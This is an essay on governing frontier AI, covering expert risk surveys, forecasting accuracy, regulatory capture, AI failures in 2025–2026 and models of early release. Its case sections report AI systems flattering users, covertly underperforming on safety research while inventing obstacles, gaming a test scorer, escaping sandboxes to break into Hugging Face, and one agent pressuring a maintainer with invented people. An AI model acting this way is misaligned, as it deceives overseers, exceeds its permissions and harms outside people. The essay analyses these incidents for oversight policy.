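Panels can also ask experts for numerical estimates. In the Delphi method, participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This reduces the influence of famous or forceful people. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three Delphi rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists academics, policymakers, corporate risk specialists and staff of state AI safety institutes among the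 participants.

The experts considered 24 risks from an earlier review that had sorted 1,725 documented ones. The 24 include discrimination, privacy loss, fraud, unemployment, environmental harm, weapons and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. For risks within their expertise, the experts divided probability among five levels of harm. The highest, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

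The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further AI-specific measures. They then repeated the exercise assuming that companies and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and all 24 stayed at 5 per cent or more. These are the averages for four of the five risks rated most severe:

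| Risk | No further AI-specific measures | Cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The definition of catastrophe is also very broad. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths about a hundred times worse than a $100 billion loss. Two experts could give the same probability when one expects an expensive cyberattack and the other a pandemic.

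The study did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. With 18 risks at 10 per cent each, that chance would be about 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but 10 per cent if they all had the same cause and struck together.

Agreement among many experts is also weaker evidence than it looks if they share the same blind spots. Suppose any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3. The average of n such experts is then only as reliable as that of

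n / (1 + 0.3(n − 1))

independent experts. For 272 people that comes to about 3.3. Nobody knows the real correlation, but people who read the same papers, and then each other's answers, are unlikely to err independently. The same problem arose with rival firms building on similar models.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite figures of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for a catastrophe by 2030, but one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths, so much of the difference may come from the definition of catastrophe. The Delphi study is better evidence that experts in many fields take these risks seriously and expect affordable measures to help. It is weaker evidence of which risk is worst, since the five highest average severity scores all fell between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

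### How accurate forecasters have been

Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent for something that happens scores 0.04, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

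Experts have a poor record of forecasting political events. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts, who did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock and colleagues found that training improved accuracy and that a small group, the "superforecasters", stayed accurate year after year. Most of the tournament questions resolved within about a year.

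In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared such markets with polls of forecasters, using more than 2,400 participants and 261 geopolitical events. The markets were more accurate than a simple average of the polls, but less accurate than an average that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and that corrected for excessive caution. Markets suit questions that resolve clearly and soon. A trader who bets on an AI catastrophe in 2050 ties up money for decades and may be unable to collect if the catastrophe happens.

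The best test of expert forecasting on AI comes from a 2022 tournament whose 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists.

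According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had on average given the AI advances that did happen a 9.7 per cent chance, and specialists had given them 24.6 per cent. For an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent and specialists 8.6 per cent. The average forecasts correspond to Brier scores of about 0.82 and 0.57, where lower is better and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Counting only the events that occurred makes any cautious forecaster look bad. Still, the misses were all underestimates, so the forecasters were probably too conservative about AI.

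This is modest support for consulting specialists, since general forecasting skill did not make up for a lack of subject knowledge. But a governance body that planned around the specialists' forecasts would have prepared too late. Participants in the tournament also estimated the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, and structured debate barely narrowed the gap. We cannot tell from their short-term record which group is right about extinction risk.

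Another weakness of surveys of AI researchers is that the answers depend on how the questions are worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for AI to match people at all tasks moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047 in one from 2023. In the later survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better than people, and others when machines could take over every occupation. The second group's median was 2116. A regulator could justify either urgency or patience by choosing which question to rely on.

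Language models may improve these forecasts. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites research in which their help made human forecasters 23 per cent more accurate. But companies can use the same help, so public experts gain no particular advantage from it.

### Getting the information

Even a good forecaster needs evidence, and the UN panel found that developers largely design their own safety evaluations and that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. Some checks require access to the model itself. For example, researchers can train a small program to estimate from a model's internal activity whether it is being honest, but outsiders cannot run that check on a closed model unless the developer gives them access. The panel also found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand how quickly AI is changing and to adapt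 their rules.

Legal powers could solve part of this problem. An approving body can specify a test and refuse approval until it gets the result. This penalizes developers for withholding results, which the market often fails to do. Weaker powers help too. Bengio and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and a California law already require developers to share some information about risks.

An expert body can demand only the tests it has thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. A model's behaviour also depends on its tools, users and surroundings, so the UN panel wants evaluators to examine the whole deployed system. That system may not exist before release, and after release the body needs reports from users, on whom the market also relies. If users run downloaded weights on their own computers, neither the developer nor the regulator can see what happens.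 An embedded evaluator would learn more about development but little about that kind of use.

### Capture and the shortage of outsiders

The classic argument against the third premise comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries often want regulation because the state can give them subsidies, keep out rivals and keep prices up. If a rule cost 100 million consumers $1 each and gave five firms $20 million each, hardly any consumers would bother to fight it, but each firm would gladly pay for lobbyists to support it. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for lorries in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them and where lorries were less of a threat to the railways' business.

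Capture can produce strict rules as well as lax ones. If approval cost $20 million per model, a company spending $1 billion on a training run would pay an extra 2 per cent, but a start-up with $10 million could not compete. The large company might welcome the rule and even ask for a stricter one. We therefore cannot rule out capture just because a regulator is tough.

Regulatory capture is also not inevitable. The US Congress removed most controls on airline fares and routes in 1978, and on road haulage in 1980, although many established firms in both industries opposed it. Later versions of the theory allow for regulators who balance an industry's interests against those of other organised groups, which for AI would include banks, hospitals and publishers. Stigler's argument also applies to the alternative to regulation, since firms that can influence a regulator can also lobby a legislature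 to limit their liability.

Capture can also happen more subtly, without lobbying, when officials see things as the industry does because they trained there, rely on it for data or hope to work there next. The risk is especially high in AI. The UN panel reports that private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and that engineering talent is concentrated in a handful of companies. A governance body that excluded everyone with industry experience would lose many of the people who understand how developers train frontier models.

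The existing panels manage this problem but do not remove it. Reviewers of the safety report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, though the writers decided which comments to accept. Members of the UN panel promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, but a promise cannot change an outlook acquired over a career. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, and Saeri and colleagues state that the bank had no influence on the data or the results.

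Experts also need independence from governments. The General Assembly confined the UN panel to non-military uses of AI, so the panel does not assess autonomous weapons, which some member governments are developing. Researchers whose funding depends on concern about AI have an interest in finding dangers. Appointing people with different, declared interests may be more realistic than looking for experts who have none.

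### Why officials lean towards delay

Suppose an official believes that a model has a probability p of doing harm worth H. If it is harmless, holding it back forgoes benefits worth B. Approval is better for society when the expected harm is smaller than the expected benefit, which means

p < B / (B + H).

If H and B are equal, the official should approve any model with less than a 50 per cent chance of doing the harm. Now say the official feels the full weight of H, through public blame, but only a tenth of B, because few people notice a false delay. The official will then approve only when

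p < 0.1B / (0.1B + H),

which is about 9 per cent. Society would be better off releasing models with risks between 9 and 50 per cent, and a perfectly honest official would hold them back.

Kolt would welcome some of this caution for catastrophic harms. But the blame a harm attracts is a poor guide to its severity. Officials who fear blame would be nervous about a medical assistant whose rare mistakes would make the news, even if it saved many more people than its mistakes killed.

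Officials can also lean toward leniency. Nobody will blame an official for a harm that nobody can trace, such as a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI. And a large developer will complain loudly about a delay, perhaps with support from a government that fears falling behind other countries. Stigler's theory and the theory of blame therefore predict opposite errors, but these need not cancel out, because the same official could be too strict with an unknown start-up and too lenient with a company that has friends in government.

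Advisers face a milder version of the same incentive. A panel loses its reputation if it misses a disaster, whereas it can say that people listened if it warns of one that never comes. The UN panel avoided telling governments when to act, but Secretary-General António Guterres told them "do not wait" at the launch of its report (UN News, 2026). The advice on timing therefore came from a political leader drawing on the panel's authority.

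A governance body could correct for this by publishing an estimate of what people lose with each month of waiting, and who loses it. If that made the official feel half of B instead of a tenth, the threshold in the example would rise from 9 to 33 per cent. A legislature could also set a deadline after which a model can go on sale unless the body gives reasons to stop it. The risk is that an understaffed body would let through models it had not finished examining. Refusal would be the safer default where the harm could be irreversible.

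Officials could also record their probability estimates and receive Brier scores, as forecasters do. But when they block a model, nobody sees what it would have done, so their mistaken delays can't be scored. Evidence from a country that approved the same model would help. So would a limited release to a few thousand users, which also makes each decision less frightening. However, a limited release works only while the developer keeps the weights private.

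## Who has found the failures of AI systems so far

Defenders of markets expect users and rivals to find the flaws in AI systems, while defenders of expert bodies expect specialists to find them sooner by testing. The failures that came to light in 2025 and 2026 provide a rough check on both expectations.

Discoveries are hard to credit because the first person to see something odd often doesn't realise what it means. The table lists whoever recognised the problem, along with any earlier signs that have been reported. The count of how long it took the public to find out starts at the earliest dated sign.

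| Pitfall | Who noticed first | Before or after release | Time until public | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users (April 2025) | Users, after some OpenAI testers had doubts | After | Immediate; OpenAI's full account took a week | OpenAI withdrew the update |
| Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system (April 2026) | Anthropic | Before | A few weeks | Anthropic limited access to selected defenders |
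| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Hugging Face, after OpenAI staff had seen early signs | Before; the main model was never meant for release | About seven weeks | OpenAI stopped the tests, then shut down the main model |
| Claude Mythos 5 attacks an open-source project (July 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | After a limited release | One week | The institute stopped the tests and tightened its controls |
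| AI models turn old PHP bugs into working attacks (August 2026) | Calif, a security firm | After | 81 days | PHP's maintainers issued a patch |
| GPT-6 Astra quietly does worse on safety research (August 2026) | OpenAI researchers | Two weeks before | 76 days | OpenAI began work on new tests and monitors |
| An OpenAI agent in training gets online (September 2026) | OpenAI, through its monitoring system | Before | Five days | OpenAI stopped the run and paused training of its strongest models |

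Developers were the first to find the failure in three of the seven cases, outside firms in two, and users and a state institute in one each. Academics were first in none of them, although they found some of the failures described earlier, such as the medical errors in Tigrinya translation software. Seven well-documented cases are too few for the tally to mean much, and how each failure was found is more informative.

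### A fault found by use

Before launching an update, OpenAI runs automated tests, has its staff try the model, and compares it with the old version on a small group of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, was released despite these checks. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. The trial users liked the new version. Some staff testers said it felt slightly off, but that was only an impression and the test and trial results were good, so OpenAI released the update.

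OpenAI finished rolling out an update to ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained about its tone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

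Although users could notice the model's flattery, only OpenAI could explain it. The company had combined several changes that each looked good alone. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this helped weaken another training signal that had kept flattery in check.

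The software developer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy "relatively thin", and mentioned that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem (Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May. It promised to test for sycophancy, to treat doubts about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to add an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback.

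This case supports the premise that users find what tests miss, and OpenAI corrected the fault quickly. But it also shows a weakness in that premise, because users enjoyed the fault and their approval misled OpenAI twice, first in training and then in the trial. If no one had complained, ratings and sales would have given OpenAI reason to keep it.

An expert panel might not have done better. OpenAI's own experts rightly suspected a problem, but a panel that saw the same favourable data would also have had to choose between trusting the data and acting on a hunch. Acting on the hunch would have been right this time. But OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and a panel that acted on every vague doubt would have held back some harmless ones.

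### A fault found by testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the Mythos 5 failure during a test of hacking skill. It asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it left them connected to the internet and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off.

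On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff received an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they found that an agent running on Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, though the agents' misconduct had begun three days earlier.

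AISI took longer to work out what had happened. It reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In some runs, AISI had set up the task wrongly, so that success appeared to require going out of bounds. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

The model may also have mistaken the real maintainer for part of the simulation. AISI examined this in a follow-up report in October 2026. Researchers let Mythos 5 continue from a summary of its actions so far, then edited the summary to say that the target was a real person who was not part of the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). When researchers asked the model separately, it often agreed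 that attacking would be harmful. Better information alone is therefore unlikely to fix the fault, so the remaining options are training and containment.

Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The 83 per cent measures how often the model attacks once it is already close to doing so. Across the whole test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

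AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and others affected. It published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. It admitted that it had kept its old policy on internet access for too long as models grew more capable, and that it had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It has since started to build one.

A public body thus found a serious pitfall, published it within days and described its own mistakes. But AISI was testing skill rather than obedience, and it learned of the attack through a general security alarm. The finding also came after a limited release, when selected organisations already had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may be true of Mythos 5, but the company had missed earlier break-ins by its models.

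AISI tested GPT-6 Astra earlier, before its public release. In simulations, the model completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*). The decision was the company's to make, and it was not necessarily a mistake, because AISI had run those tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

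### Warning signs that insiders underrated

OpenAI's staff had several chances to catch the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and should have been isolated from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first sign came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and they decided the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing two days later.

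The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to autonomous AI agents but says nobody yet knew which model powered them. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

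Hugging Face found a second pitfall during its investigation. It wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their misuse filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. As the victim of the attack, Hugging Face was well placed to notice that the filters obstructed its investigation.

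OpenAI then invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

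Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Early reports had said they were trying to steal the test's answers. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway, so locking up the answers would not have removed the incentive to cheat.

Even so, OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. It set the period they could cover, which began on 26 June, and excluded its own response. It could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The May warnings are public because OpenAI chose to describe them in its own 37-page account, published the same day as the outside report (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging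 Face* (2026)).

OpenAI did better in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September. One success doesn't show that OpenAI's monitoring had become reliable, but it is what we would hope to see from a company that had learned from July.

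### A fault that staff found by using the model

OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-6 Astra did poor work on safety research when they used it in their jobs. On 20 August 2026 some of them reported that the model added needless preconditions, dropped solutions that worked and claimed obstacles that did not exist. One researcher made no progress for days on a project about sabotage by AI models, then switched to a different model and moved ahead quickly. These details come from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's findings.

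To check the complaints, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

OpenAI's automated monitors for misbehaviour had not flagged the original sessions. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams, who thinks the model probably finds such tasks sketchy but does not want to refuse openly. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to hold back safety work, though it could not rule out motives the model never wrote down.

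This was learning by use, but inside the company. Ordinary customers might never have seen the fault, because they seldom ask a chatbot to help test whether AI models sabotage research. Noticing it took someone who knew the work well enough to recognise a bad excuse.

OpenAI released Astra two weeks after the first complaints and published its findings two months later, on 4 November. Until then, outside safety researchers who used the model had no public warning that it might be quietly doing less than they asked. OpenAI needed some of that time to design the experiment and look for a cause, which it never fully established. It also published an embarrassing result with no apparent legal duty to do so. An outside body with a right to early notice could have warned other researchers sooner, even before anyone understood the cause.

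### Old bugs that AI made dangerous

The PHP flaws were ordinary programming errors in the language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. They count as an AI pitfall because models that anyone could buy helped people turn them into attacks. PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). They did not think it urgent and debated how to fix it without breaking other software. The foundation that looks after PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

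The maintainers' assessment of the bug was reasonable while the only attackers were human. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that a researcher at the security firm Wiz told WIRED the bug had been of no use to an attacker, "at least, not a human one". The assessment became outdated when the available models improved, though the bug had not changed.

On 30 July OpenAI invited Calif, another security firm, to join a programme that lets researchers use its models to look for flaws in open-source software. Two days later, Calif's Ryan Austin found several routes of attack. Calif reported the first flaw to PHP on 11 August, the maintainers confirmed it on 15 August, and Calif sent its second report on 21 August. Wiz independently found the same two flaws with models from Google and OpenAI, the first on 19 August (OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026)). OpenAI later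 found them independently too.

By late August, the people who could repair PHP knew about both flaws, which is what matters most in discovery. The public heard nothing until the patch came out on 21 October, and this silence protected websites while the maintainers worked. Wiz also prepared defences with PHP's team, OpenAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft and others, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026).

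The secret partly leaked before the announcement. Decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded attempts to exploit the flaws about four days earlier, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. After the announcement, there were millions of attempts. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution. Attackers ran code on some decoys, but the PHP Foundation said a few days after the patch that it knew of no successful attack on a real site.

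Anthropic had seen the general danger months before. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, its staff found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In a few weeks they used it to find thousands of such flaws, more than 99 per cent of which were still unpatched when Anthropic published its results. The company offered the model only to selected organisations that defend important software, and committed $100 million in usage credits. AISI also tested the model and confirmed that it was a step up from earlier ones (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

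The two discoveries fit Hayek's division of knowledge fairly well. Before the model's release, specialists in a laboratory established the general fact that AI could now exploit obscure bugs. People working on one piece of software found the particular bug. The laboratory's early discovery also gained only limited time, since less than four months after Anthropic restricted its model, researchers had broken PHP with help from products made by Anthropic's competitors.

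### What incident databases count

Databases of AI incidents cover far more failures than any list of famous cases. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile from news coverage, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, reaching incident number 1,618. But Atherton (2026), one of its editors, warns that many of these incidents happened before May. The additions also included a cluster from Kosovo because the editors had gathered reports from there. The count therefore depends on the editors' work as well as on the number of failures.

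The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the same database by type. In one version, only 2 per cent of incidents arose before deployment. The figure mostly reflects how incidents got into the database, so defenders of markets cannot cite it as proof that use reveals nearly everything. Suppose developers catch 90 of 100 faults before release and fix them without telling anyone, while the other ten cause harm that journalists report. A database built from news would then show that every fault arose after release.

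The tracker also classed 51 per cent of incidents as intentional. Of the 426 in the malicious-use category, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. A thousand scams with cloned voices would count as a thousand incidents, even though the pitfall was known after the first few. Incident counts are therefore good evidence of which harms are common but much weaker evidence of who discovers new ones.

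News coverage has biases of its own. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents, that not all of those reach the database, and that some of the recent rise comes from closer media scrutiny. According to a roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026), reporting in languages other than English is especially important for tracking scams, which often imitate people or institutions known only locally. Countries where few reporters cover AI incidents will look safer than they are.

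Definitions also vary. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that there is no agreed definition of a serious incident and that the totals for past years keep changing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents from hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor uses AI-generated text to explain its labels. For example, it labelled a warning about agents' access to personal data as a hazard; nobody had been harmed. Counting hazards together with incidents would give a much larger total without identifying any additional harm.

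Incident databases that rely on news reports mostly miss failures inside companies until somebody publishes them. METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies in a single report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Journalists could not have reported most of these from the outside.

### Whether firms find most failures first

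Developers probably find most failures first. They have their models before anyone else, and they hold records that outsiders can't search without their help. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic scanned its past test transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the four incidents it already knew of and no others as serious.

But only the companies know how many faults they catch and how many they overlook, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Seeing a sign first also achieves little if nobody acts on it. OpenAI saw its agents misbehaving weeks before Hugging Face did, yet Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o, and PHP's maintainers knew about their bug. In each case the people closest to the system saw a sign of the problem but underrated it. An outsider with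 less to lose by stopping might have given them a reason to take it more seriously. AISI was slow to rethink internet access, which suggests that public bodies can develop the same habits.

Outsiders can find more than firms let them see. Users noticed without anyone's permission that GPT-4o was flattering them. Hugging Face found the break-in in its own records. Wiz used commercial models to find the PHP flaws. Calif had joined OpenAI's programme, but Austin said that he used no special models and no tools that others could not get.

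The claim is much closer to true for models that a company keeps to itself. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used, so no customer could have reported its faults. Outsiders learned of it because it attacked one of them. AISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements, and METR's investigators worked on terms that OpenAI set. As companies use their strongest models more internally, they will learn less from customers, and the public will depend more on staff who speak up or on outsiders the companies let in.

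Access by invitation can also affect what outsiders write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of their report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft accidents. Legal powers of access would let investigators worry less about being invited back, but might also make companies more careful about what they write down.

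Many of the finds cannot be credited to expert bodies or market competition alone. To catch Mythos 5, AISI relied on public money, a private company's model and help from a project maintainer who refused to be bullied. The PHP discovery combined OpenAI's programme, Calif's expertise and tools that anyone could buy. Market competition may not deserve full credit for the companies' finds, because some of those companies expected public testers to examine the same model. Likewise, AISI could test a model only because a company had built it and agreed to share it.

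The known failures are also a selected sample, made up of those that harmed somebody, that a company chose to disclose or that a journalist pursued. It leaves out faults that companies fixed quietly or that nobody has noticed, and there is no reason to think these resemble the rest. A company that publishes its failures will look worse than one that hides them, so OpenAI appears often here partly because it disclosed its own.

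Nobody has tried the alternative. In 2025 and 2026, no public body had the staff and legal power to demand any test it wanted from every frontier developer and to hold back a model until it saw the results. The US government came closest when it used export controls to restrict Mythos 5 in June 2026, but it acted on national security concerns rather than as part of a general search for faults. An approval body with access to OpenAI's records might have stopped the agents in May, or it might have seen a few odd messages between them and decided, as OpenAI's staff did in June, that the test could continue.

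METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. If the logs included faults that companies caught early and fixed quietly, they would fill in much of what is missing from the public record. Researchers could then estimate how often a company's own tests catch faults, and how often serious faults get past those tests and reach people outside the company.

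## When releasing early teaches more than waiting

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2025 interview that AI's risks were real and that the only proper way to address them was to "ship product and learn". GPT-4o's flattery fits his view, since users exposed it within days of its release. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill is a counterexample, because Anthropic's staff measured it before any customer had the model. Whether a society should speed up a technology or slow it down depends a great deal on which of these cases is typical.

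Economists have built mathematical models of both early release and waiting. Their advice differs mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of harm and whether anyone can undo a release.

### If people can undo the release

In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Gans (2024) asked what anyone would learn from such a pause if the harms appear only in use.

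In his model, society chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods, from none (0) to full adoption (1). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and then each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. A benefit in the second period counts only δ times as much as one in the first. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the level of adoption, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

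Suppose society adopts AI fully and can abandon it later. It expects b − μd in the first period. With probability 1 − μ the technology is harmless and brings b again in the second period. Otherwise people stop using it and get nothing more. The total expected value is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

Never adopting AI is worth zero, so full adoption pays as long as this total isn't negative, which means

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

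Gans's January 2024 manuscript gives the denominator of the cut-off formula as d − δb, but his own inequality gives d + δb. If b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9, the correct cut-off is a 39 per cent chance of harm, while the printed formula gives 61 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance of harm, the printed formula would therefore allow full adoption, despite an expected loss of 0.55.

If the chance of harm is 30 per cent, someone who could learn nothing would refuse the technology, because the expected damage of 1.2 exceeds the benefit of 1. But full adoption also reveals whether the technology is safe. It loses 0.2 in the first period, and what it reveals makes the second period worth 0.63, for a total of 0.43.

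A smaller release does worse. If 10 per cent of society adopts and no harm appears, the estimated chance of harm falls only from 30 to about 28 per cent. Adoption is worthwhile only when that chance is below 25 per cent, so the trial brings an expected loss without changing anybody's decision. With these numbers, a first release must reach about 30 per cent of society to be worthwhile, and full adoption is best.

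Small trials look poor in Gans's model, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary practice or with his own advice. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) recommended more small-scale experiments, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. The model gives this result because he assumes that the chance of detection rises only in proportion to use, and because there are only two periods. He suggests that with more rounds, starting small could be worthwhile, since the reassurance would accumulate.

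### If nobody can undo it

Some releases are permanent or nearly permanent. Gans models this by requiring adoption in the second period to be at least as high as in the first. If harm appears, society is stuck with whatever it has already adopted. If no harm appears and people are reassured enough, they adopt the rest.

Call first-period adoption x. The expected value is then

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

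The first part is what society would get by adopting x now and everything later, regardless of what it learned in between. The second part is the value of learning. If the technology is harmful, society has a chance x of discovering this in time to avoid adopting the remaining 1 − x, which saves d − b per unit. This value is zero at x = 0, where society discovers nothing, and at x = 1, where it has already adopted everything.

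If people can't abandon the technology once they adopt it, every level of adoption loses at a 30 per cent chance of harm. The best level, about 38 per cent, loses 0.07, and full adoption loses 0.38, so society should leave the technology alone. The same technology was worth 0.43 when people could abandon it, so keeping the old way of doing things available is worth 0.43 in this example. Gans therefore wants governments to look for ways to make AI adoption more reversible.

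At a 20 per cent chance of harm the expected value is

0.2(x + 0.9) + 0.54x(1 − x).

It peaks where 0.2 + 0.54(1 − 2x) = 0, which gives x of about 0.69. Adopting that much is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption. (The manuscript's printed formula for partial adoption would give 0.94, but it doesn't follow from the expected value either.)

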